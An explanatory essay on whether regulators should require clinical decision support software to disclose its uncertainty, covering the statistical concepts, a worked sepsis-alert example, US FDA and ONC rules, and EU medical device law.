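# Should regulators require clinical decision support software to disclose its uncertainty?

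## What it means to disclose uncertainty, and what a regulator must decide

Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, to help prevent, diagnose or treat disease. The law treats some, but not all, of this software as a medical device. Its output may be a risk score, a mark on a scan or a suggested diagnosis, and any of these can be wrong. Uncertainty disclosure means telling users how far wrong an output may be. Such disclosure is far from standard. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers publish thousands of these models a year, and that most give a single figure with no indication of how uncertain it is.

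Clinical decision support products produce different kinds of output, so a duty to disclose uncertainty would require something different from each. QRISK3 is a calculator that gives the probability that a person will develop cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. British general practitioners often use it when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. An image reader takes a CT scan or an X-ray and marks a suspected nodule, for example, or assigns a category. A language-model assistant, which uses the same technology as a chatbot, takes a patient's symptoms and test results and writes possible diagnoses or a treatment plan in prose. The products also differ in legal status. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software that analyses a medical image as a device, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements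 against some calculators of future cardiovascular risk.

### Four meanings of "uncertainty"

People who call for software to disclose its uncertainty may have any of four things in mind.

Performance-level uncertainty is how often the software errs across a tested group. The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. A study can only estimate these rates. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that a different sample of patients would probably have produced different numbers. A confidence interval shows how much the estimates could vary from sample to sample, and it narrows as the study grows. It does not capture bias, such as the error from recruiting unrepresentative patients, which recruiting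 more of the same patients would not correct.

A predicted risk is also a statement of uncertainty, because nobody knows whether a particular patient will have the outcome. Riley and colleagues suggest a doctor might explain a predicted 0.3 risk of dying within five years by saying that, of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, about 70 would be alive at five years and 30 would not.

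The risk figure itself can also be uncertain. CRASH, a web tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval can be much wider. Riley and colleagues used the same method to build two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The small-sample model gave one patient a risk of 0.24 with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58, from fairly low to very high.

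Finally, the software may lack an input it needs, or it may be used on a patient or with a scanner unlike those in its test data, a difference known as distribution shift. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) lists missing values in health records and variation between scanners as typical problems. In these cases a warning is the useful disclosure, because a number the software computes without a blood test it needs may look as precise as any other.

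Doubt about the risk and problems with the input are both forms of case-level uncertainty, because they affect how much to trust the output for a particular patient. Case-level uncertainty and error rates cannot substitute for each other. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* that users need to know both a model's general accuracy and the degree of confidence in each prediction.

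### Why a 30% risk is not 30% confidence

Suppose a screen shows "sepsis: 30%". Read as a risk, this means that about 30 in 100 such patients have sepsis. The same 30% could rest on very strong evidence, with an interval of 28% to 32%, or on very weak evidence, with an interval of 5% to 75%.

A "confidence score" may be yet another quantity. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) defines one as C = 1 − H / log K, where K is the number of possible answers and H is their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them. C is about 0.12 for a patient with a 30% chance of sepsis and a 70% chance of no sepsis, and about 0.81 for a patient with a 3% chance of sepsis. Three screens could therefore correctly show the first patient as "30%" (the risk), "70%" (the probability of the likelier answer, no sepsis) and "12%" (the confidence score). A rule requiring manufacturers to "display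 confidence" without defining the word would permit any of these.

The 70% version is the most worrying. Software that reports only its most likely answer would show "no sepsis" for this patient. That answer would usually be right, but a 30% chance of a condition that kills quickly is an emergency. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) uses hypothetical cases to argue more generally that a model can correctly pick the most probable diagnosis and still lead a clinician to underestimate the danger. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of software that detects an irregular heart rhythm, adds that a confidence score alone does not show whether acting on the prediction would help.

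Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible, because two patients with identical readings may have different outcomes and even the best possible model could not tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and better data or methods can reduce it. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* shows both in one model. Patients with a mid-range antibody level and a normal count of one type of white blood cell have a 44% probability of allergic sensitization, because some patients in that group are sensitized and others are not. For a rarer combination of results, the estimate is based on only 36 participants, so the probability itself is unreliable.

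Epistemic uncertainty is easy to underestimate. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, split it into three parts. Estimation uncertainty arises because another sample of patients would have produced a slightly different model. Model uncertainty arises because another analyst could reasonably have chosen another method. Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals measure things differently and treat different people. The team trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and ran all of them on the same 100 patients. With training sets of 10,000 synthetic patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only the sample varied. The average span was 0.39 when the method, the measurements and the source hospital varied as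 well. The models were good by the usual test, since on average they would rank a patient with cancer above a patient without it about 93% of the time. Even so, at a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models would lead to a different decision from the majority for a given patient.

A 95% interval computed in the usual way captures the sampling uncertainty, the 0.04, but leaves out most of the 0.39. It would satisfy a rule that requires software to display an interval, yet badly understate the uncertainty. Regulators can't require the patient's "true" risk instead because, as Barreñada and colleagues point out, a risk always belongs to a group of similar people, and anyone belongs to indefinitely many such groups.

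A reasonable argument against displaying the uncertainty interval is that a doctor must either treat or not treat, and a single well-made estimate, compared with a threshold, is enough for that choice. Riley and colleagues partly agree, in that they do not want doctors to pass the uncertainty on to every patient by default, since it can confuse or alarm. But they want models to quantify and present it because the interval shows how strong the evidence is, and so whether to look for more before acting. They also show that accounting for uncertainty can change the estimate itself. In their prostate cancer example, a patient wants a biopsy if his risk is 5% or more. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, while averaging over the model's uncertainty gives 4.7%, which reverses the decision.

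Width alone is a poor guide to whether an uncertainty interval deserves attention. Doctors commonly consider statins once a patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk reaches 10%. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* compares a risk interval of 30% to 95% with one of 5% to 30%. The wider interval is entirely above the threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't change the decision, but the narrower one includes risks on both sides of 10%, so the uncertainty affects whether to prescribe a statin.

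### A sepsis tool, worked through

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and many hospitals run software that scores inpatients for it around the clock. Suppose a tool of this kind scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Its specificity is 90%, so it raises false alerts for 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct. This percentage is called the positive predictive value. About seven in ten alerts are false, even though "90% specificity" may sound as if nearly all of them are right.

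The 80% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 cases. Detecting 40 of 50 gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 67% to 89%, so the tool may miss anywhere from one case in nine to one in three. If the tool had detected 400 of 500 cases, the interval would be about 76% to 83%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is, so a manufacturer cannot give one figure that holds everywhere. At a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool would produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%.

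Real tools vary more than this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a model from the records company Epic. As of August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using the model. At thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity, positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct) ranged from 13% to 26% across four health systems. Differences in prevalence do not fully explain this range. Sepsis was more common among the patients analysed at the University of Michigan than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (4.1% against 1.8%), but a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct (13% against 20%) because the model's specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth.

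A tool's measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% for the same Epic model when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and about 4% when they counted every score. A disclosure that doesn't say which was counted could make this value look more than three times as high as staff find it in use.

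Disclosure can happen in three places. Labelling is the written information that comes with the product, which EU law calls instructions for use. A public summary is a document that anyone can read, such as a patient or a hospital comparing products. The screen is what the clinician sees while making the decision. Some of the invented tool's figures do not fit in all three places.

| What there is to disclose | Labelling | Public summary | Screen |
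|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80% (67% to 89%), specificity of 90% | Yes, with a description of the patients tested | Yes | Possible, but identical for every patient |
| Positive predictive value of 30% | Yes, with the 5% prevalence behind it | Yes, with the same condition | Useful beside an alert if it reflects the local hospital |
| This patient's predicted risk | Only an explanation of the scale | No | Yes |
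| Interval around this patient's risk | The method and the typical width | The typical width | Yes |
| Missing or unfamiliar input | A list of known conditions | The same list in plain words | Yes, when it happens |

The 30% positive predictive value is an average over all 135 alerts. One flagged patient may have a predicted risk of 15% and another 80%, so showing "30% of alerts are correct" beside both would be misleading about each patient, even though it accurately describes the tool.

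### Calibration, abstention and reliance

A tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the condition. Calibration can fail in a new population. In a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues use as an illustration, patients with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk between about 25% and 45% in the validation data. Calibration is also a property of groups. If the sepsis tool gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 5%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help clinicians distinguish between patients. A regulator who verifies calibration therefore learns that the risks are right on average, but learns little about the uncertainty of any individual estimate.

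Abstention means that the software withholds an output because the case is too uncertain. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, recommends it for epistemic uncertainty, when the model's own limits make an estimate unreliable. *MedBayes-Lite* defers to the clinician whenever the confidence score falls below a chosen value. Abstention can leave clinicians without a score when they need one. The Epic model's developer advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care when no complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a count, so those patients had no usable score in time. A busy clinician may take a blank screen for good news, so the software needs to disclose an abstention as much as it does a number.

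Whether any of this helps depends on what clinicians do with it. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, either by following a wrong one or by missing a problem that the software did not flag. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, names this bias. In the invented hospital, a doctor who starts antibiotics on all 135 alerts shows it, and so does one who stops looking for sepsis in the 865 patients without an alert, 10 of whom have it. The opposite fault is rejecting correct advice, an easy habit to fall into when seven alerts in ten are false. Appropriate reliance means following the software when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, stresses that this requires being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

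That ability is easy to confuse with simply following advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% of decisions as the researchers added detail and explanations to the advice. But participants got no better at spotting wrong advice. The score rose because they followed the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time, so following it every time would have scored 75%.

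### What the regulator has to settle

The regulator must choose which kind of uncertainty to require. Error rates with intervals are familiar, and manufacturers of tested devices already run the studies that produce them. Case-level figures apply to the individual patient, but they depend on estimation methods that vary in quality. Barreñada and colleagues hold that benefit across a population is enough to justify using a model, even where two equally useful models would treat the same person differently. On that view, error rates support the decision to allow or buy a product, and case-level disclosure supports the decision about a patient.

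The regulator must also choose which software to cover. A requirement limited to products with regulatory clearance may miss much of the software hospitals use. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* that its product was the first of its kind to clear FDA review. If that is right, the Epic model had by then spread to hundreds of hospitals without such a clearance. But a requirement that covered all decision support software, including simple reminders, would make clinicians read caveats about software that rarely misleads anyone.

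Where a disclosure should appear depends on who will read it. A hospital committee choosing a product has time to study a table of intervals, but a nurse responding to an alert does not. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles that FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, lists confidence intervals and known mismatches with the test data among the limitations worth communicating. It also suggests on-screen warnings that appear under specific conditions, such as when certain input features are present. Such a warning would suit the missing blood count better than a line in a manual.

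Someone must also check the numbers. A false statement of uncertainty can be worse than none, because it makes a wrong decision look rigorous. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who is overconfident because they believe an interval contains the true value 95% of the time, when it does so only 80% of the time. Checking the invented tool's "30%" would require outcome records for many patients with scores near 30%. Hospitals hold those records, so a rule that makes the manufacturer solely responsible for verification would also have to give it access to them.

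## What United States rules already require

US federal law has no general rule that clinical decision support software must disclose its uncertainty. What a company has to tell users depends mainly on whether its software counts as a medical device. Until the end of December 2026, it also depends on whether the software comes with a certified electronic health record.

Statutes passed by Congress and regulations issued by federal agencies under those statutes are binding. Agencies also publish nonbinding guidance on how they interpret the law. FDA explains in its guidance that "should" marks a recommendation, so a company may use a different approach if it satisfies the statute. Much of what FDA has written about uncertainty in clinical decision support software is guidance, and some of that is only a draft.

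### Which software is a medical device

Device status matters because it brings FDA oversight, which for many products includes a review before sale. According to FDA, Congress took some decision support software out of the device definition in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this statute, software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

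1. **Images and signals.** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. **Medical information.** Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
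4. **Independent review.** Its purpose is to let the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

FDA's interpretation of these criteria is guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the latest revision on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January, FDA replaced it with a version that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions, to match the 6 January policy. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA kept many of its existing policies, and the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory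 shift.

The criterion on images and signals settles many cases by itself. Software that marks a nodule on a CT scan or looks for an irregular rhythm in a heart tracing fails it and is a device. For other measurements, the answer depends on how often they are taken. Software can use a single laboratory blood glucose result and still fall outside the device definition, because that result is medical information. Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. Any software that advises patients or caregivers instead of professionals is also a device, whatever its inputs.

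FDA reads the criterion on recommendations as allowing options but not directives. Software may offer a list of treatments, even a ranked one, but software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment does not meet the criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, FDA intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is legally still a device, but FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it. FDA could end this policy without a change in the law.

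FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against the software in the left-hand column but does intend to oversee the variant in the right-hand column.

| No enforcement intended | Variant that FDA oversees | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
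| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Urgency |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
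| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings | Input |

These distinctions don't depend on the size of the uncertainty. FDA would classify a cardiovascular calculator built from 500 patients the same way as one built from 40,000, even though the first might estimate risk far less reliably. FDA does give some weight to the quality of the evidence. For example, it would oversee the calculator if the software also used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. But this tests whether an input belongs in the calculation, and a developer can pass the test without working out how far the result may be wrong.

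### What a clinician must be able to review

The criterion on independent review is the only one of the four that leads to disclosure. To meet it, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, and list the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they need to be. It should also explain in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and describe the data so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The results of any validation studies should be included too, with limitations such as groups of patients in which the software's performance is untested or highly variable.

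These recommendations concern the product as a whole. FDA's last recommendation is that the output provide relevant information about the individual patient and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. Another product uses the daily step counts of patients with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up, and flags days without data and unusually variable measurements. A third ranks cancer drugs by the results of published studies and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether it assigned treatments at random.

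FDA does not ask for a confidence score, an interval around a patient's risk, or a confidence interval around sensitivity or specificity. A calculator could therefore show a patient's risk without its interval, even if that interval were wide, as long as it reported missing inputs and described its development and testing. The missing-input warning is still valuable, and it is easier to produce than an interval because software can detect an empty field without a statistical model of its own errors.

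FDA also warns against information overload. It recommends that developers put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. It says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. The advice on overload could support leaving intervals out, or showing them on the main screen only when they cross a treatment threshold.

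Companies have no duty to meet the independent-review criterion, but software that doesn't meet it is legally a device. FDA describes a product that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and the labelling explains its purpose, users and outputs. FDA would still treat it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, give details of whether the development and validation data were independent, or identify the variables that most influenced a recommendation.

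This gives companies a strong reason to disclose, since the alternative may be an FDA review. The weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether it has disclosed enough. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to determine whether their software is a device. A developer that wrongly decides its software is not a device will have no reason to apply to FDA, so FDA may not see the mistake until the product is in use.

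### Why urgent software is treated differently

Disclosure cannot keep every product outside device law. FDA thinks software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users cannot adequately consider other information. FDA therefore classes software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect stroke or sepsis and raise an alert, or if it identifies patients who may be having a heart attack.

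This reasoning limits what a disclosure rule can achieve. If a nurse has no time to examine the basis for a sepsis alert, a fuller explanation on the screen will not make the alert safer. Someone has to examine that basis beforehand, and in the US that is FDA. But FDA's argument is about reviewing the basis for a recommendation, which takes minutes. It does not rule out a short note that a nurse can read at a glance, such as "no blood count available".

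Practice has not always followed the guidance. For example, Epic's sepsis model spread, apparently without FDA clearance. FDA's statement that such alerts are devices is an interpretation of the statute, and it affects practice only if companies accept it or FDA enforces it.

### Binding rules for particular types of device

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For class II, the middle class, it can set "special controls", which are requirements for a particular type of device. These appear in regulations, and a manufacturer must meet them to sell a device of that type.

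Special controls can include disclosure of error, as in 21 CFR 892.2080, the regulation for software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's worklist. It requires the labelling to report test results with their statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. The labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail or perform worse than expected, such as poor image quality. The regulation therefore already requires disclosure of uncertainty about the software's overall performance, but it does not require the software to show the radiologist how uncertain its result is for an individual scan.

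FDA continues to add classifications of this kind. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final orders from 30 November. One covers software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue. The other covers software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. The special controls for the endoscopy software address risks including algorithm failure and false positives. FDA published both orders almost three years after the classifications began to apply in December 2023.

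Special controls let FDA fit the requirements to the errors that matter for each type of product. For example, a missed bleed on a brain scan and a false mark on an endoscopy image call for different figures. But FDA sets these requirements one product type at a time, and they don't apply to software that falls outside the device definition.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA has drafted broader recommendations for all devices that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, covers what companies should include when they apply to market such a device and how they should design and maintain it. Every page of the draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even the final version will be non-binding.

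The draft goes further on labelling than the guidance on software outside the device definition. FDA recommends there that manufacturers give performance estimates with confidence intervals and state the device's known limitations. A hospital could tell from the interval whether a sensitivity of 80% comes from 50 cases or 500.

The draft also recommends that the public summary, which FDA publishes after authorising a device, include the statistical confidence of the device's predictions, "as applicable". This comes close to case-level uncertainty, although a public summary cannot cover an individual patient. A manufacturer whose software computes no measure of confidence could also reasonably take "as applicable" to mean that it has nothing to report, even though its users may need the warning most.

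FDA also recommends repeatability studies, which test whether a device gives the same result when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions. If two scans of the same patient, taken minutes apart, produce risks of 12% and 31%, a doctor should not put much weight on either. Good repeatability does not show that the results are accurate, because software can make the same mistake every time.

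FDA also cautions that transparency alone may not be enough to control a significant risk. If software often misses cancers in patients with dense breast tissue, the manufacturer can warn radiologists in the labelling, but the software will still miss those cancers. The manufacturer may have to improve the software or restrict its use. FDA's position on software for urgent decisions is based on a similar idea, that some errors are too dangerous to rely on users to catch.

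FDA has been slow to finish this guidance, which was still a draft in October 2026, 21 months after publication. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, the head of FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that the agency was considering comments on the draft. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October that the final version was among FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. Manufacturers can use the draft to judge what FDA's reviewers are likely to ask for, but a hospital cannot cite it as a rule that a supplier has broken.

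### Generative AI

The recommendations so far suit software that produces a number or a category. Generative AI, which includes language models, writes text and can give different answers to the same question. In November 2024, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to discuss devices that use generative AI. FDA's briefing paper for the meeting, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), set no policy.

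In that paper, FDA mostly discussed its own uncertainty as a regulator. A generative model can take on many new tasks, so the limits of a device's output may be unclear, which makes it hard for FDA to confirm the device's intended use. This is a serious problem in device law because the intended use helps determine the risk class and the requirements. If a company sells software to summarise pathology reports, and the software also suggests a diagnosis when a doctor asks, FDA has to decide whether it is regulating a summary tool or a diagnostic one. An error rate for the summaries would be little help in judging the diagnoses.

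The paper also discusses hallucinations, which are false statements that the model generates in response to a prompt. FDA is particularly concerned about those that look authentic to the user. Hallucinations are hard to cover with a disclosure rule because a fluent paragraph has no obvious place for an uncertainty interval, and a general notice that the software may make mistakes applies equally to true and false sentences.

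Generative software can also stay outside FDA's active oversight. The January 2026 guidance includes the example of software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a professional to review and finalise. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software if it meets the remaining criteria, and a language-model assistant could perform the same function. For the criterion on independent review, FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software's recommendations, but the developer of a language-model assistant may be unable to do this well. FDA observed in 2024 that the datasets for generative models are often so large that developers cannot know everything in them. The company that sells the assistant has usually adapted a model that another company trained, so it may know even less.

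The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive. FDA followed the two meetings with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, including how to assess risk, how to monitor devices after sale and whether to evaluate them by their competency. The comment period ended on 19 October. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA therefore has little experience to draw on if it wants to specify how such a device should express uncertainty.

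### Disclosure through electronic health records

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has come closer to imposing a general disclosure duty. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so large suppliers have good reason to seek it. In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a regulation known as HTI-1, which set new certification requirements for decision support and predictive models (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)).

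Under HTI-1, certified software that offers a predictive tool must give users access to a set of facts about the tool, called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that there are 31 and that the requirement began in January 2025. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance, and how the developer validated it and will maintain and monitor it. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, adds that the attributes must be in plain language. Users can view them directly on the screen or through a link.

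People often call this set of facts a "model card". It resembles the information that FDA recommends for independent review, but a developer that leaves out the validation results fails a certification requirement under HTI-1, whereas under FDA's guidance it risks having its software treated as a device. HTI-1 also applies to predictive tools because they come with a certified record, whether or not they are devices, so it covers sepsis alerts and readmission scores that FDA has never reviewed.

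HTI-1 is limited as a way of disclosing uncertainty because the attributes describe the tool rather than the patient. A doctor who follows the link from a readmission score can learn how well the model performed in testing, but not whether this patient's score is unusually uncertain. Because the rule allows the information to sit behind a link, it suits a hospital committee better than a doctor on a busy shift.

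In December 2025 ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 that would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven, and the model card change is one of those revisions. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office justified the change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and consistency with the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

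ONC proposed to abolish the requirement less than a year after it took effect. That left little time to show an effect on patients, especially for information that helps hospitals choose software, which they may do only every few years. The argument about clinical utility is still a serious one, because a disclosure that nobody uses costs money and protects no one. But the lack of evidence at that point was a reason to study how hospitals used the model cards, rather than to conclude that the cards were useless.

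*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes ONC's final rule as significantly scaled back. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still eliminates the model card requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), and Nonalgorithmic reports that it also removes the duty to apply risk management. The $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

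ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with a few changes following on 1 January 2027. Until then, the source attributes remain a binding certification requirement. Afterwards, a hospital that wants to know how its supplier validated a readmission score will have to ask, unless the score is a device and FDA's rules for that type of device require the supplier to disclose this information.

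FDA and ONC belong to the same government department but currently differ on model cards. ONC is abolishing the model card, while FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices includes a sample one for manufacturers to follow. The draft was issued in January 2025, before the change of administration, and FDA may drop the sample from the final version.

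## What European Union rules already require

In the European Union, most software that advises clinicians about individual patients is a medical device, and medical device law already requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of the devices' accuracy. The AI Act, a newer law, sets more detailed requirements for accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a pending reform could prevent them from ever applying directly. Neither law expressly requires software to show how uncertain its output is for a particular patient.

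The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), contains the rule on limits of accuracy. An EU regulation binds companies directly, without national legislation. The AI Act is also a regulation, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first legal framework on AI anywhere.

### How software becomes a device

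Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer states that it is intended for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. A chatbot sold as a diagnostic assistant is therefore a device, but a general chatbot built on the same technology does not become one just because a doctor asks it about a rash.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The French trade association Snitem had brought the case under the directive that preceded the MDR. Software that only stores, transmits or looks up records is not a device, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities agree on how to read the MDR. EU law has no exemption like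 the American one for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, so a manufacturer cannot avoid device regulation by explaining its software's reasoning.

Hospitals that build their own software are exempt from most of the MDR if they use it only in-house and meet certain conditions, such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would serve their patients as well. The software must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, which include the rule on accuracy.

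### Rule 11

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). Rule 11 in Annex VIII sets the class of most decision support software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

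A literal reading of Rule 11 would put much hospital software in class III, because a wrong decision about a very sick patient can kill. The MDCG's guidance narrows this by making the class also depend on how much the output determines what happens next. For a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next steps in care is in IIb, and software that only informs the clinician is in IIa. The guidance puts image-analysis software that guides acute stroke treatment in class III, and software that ranks chemotherapy options in IIa.

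The class determines who checks the manufacturer's claims. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares that its product complies. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the manufacturer's compliance. Class III devices also need a public summary of their safety and clinical performance. Rule 11 therefore affects whether a notified body checks an accuracy figure and whether the public can see it.

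Some older software, much of it in class I under the earlier directive, has not reached this stage. A 2023 amendment lets these products stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their design does not change significantly and the manufacturer applied to a notified body in time.

### What manufacturers must state

The general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR apply to devices of every class. Under point 15.1, diagnostic devices and devices with a measuring function must be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose. The point ends: "The limits of accuracy shall be indicated by the manufacturer." Point 17.1 requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability and reliability, which could be difficult for a language-model assistant.

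Under point 23.4 of the MDR, the instructions for use must cover the intended patients and users, the device's performance characteristics, any residual risks, and the warnings and limitations users need to know. If the device has a measuring function, the instructions must also give the degree of accuracy the manufacturer claims for it. Class I and IIa devices don't need instructions if people can use them safely without them, but a manufacturer would struggle to argue this for a risk score.

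All of these requirements concern known limitations or uncertainty about the software's overall performance, and none mentions a confidence interval. A manufacturer could therefore report a sensitivity without revealing how few cases it comes from, although a notified body could ask for the interval when it reviews the clinical evidence.

Annex I limits how far a manufacturer can rely on warnings. It ranks safe design first among the ways of controlling risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then information for users. Article 7 also prohibits misleading users, including by failing to tell them about a likely risk of using the device as intended. Advertising "90% accuracy" without saying that most alerts are false could arguably breach Article 7.

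### Does "limits of accuracy" cover a probability?

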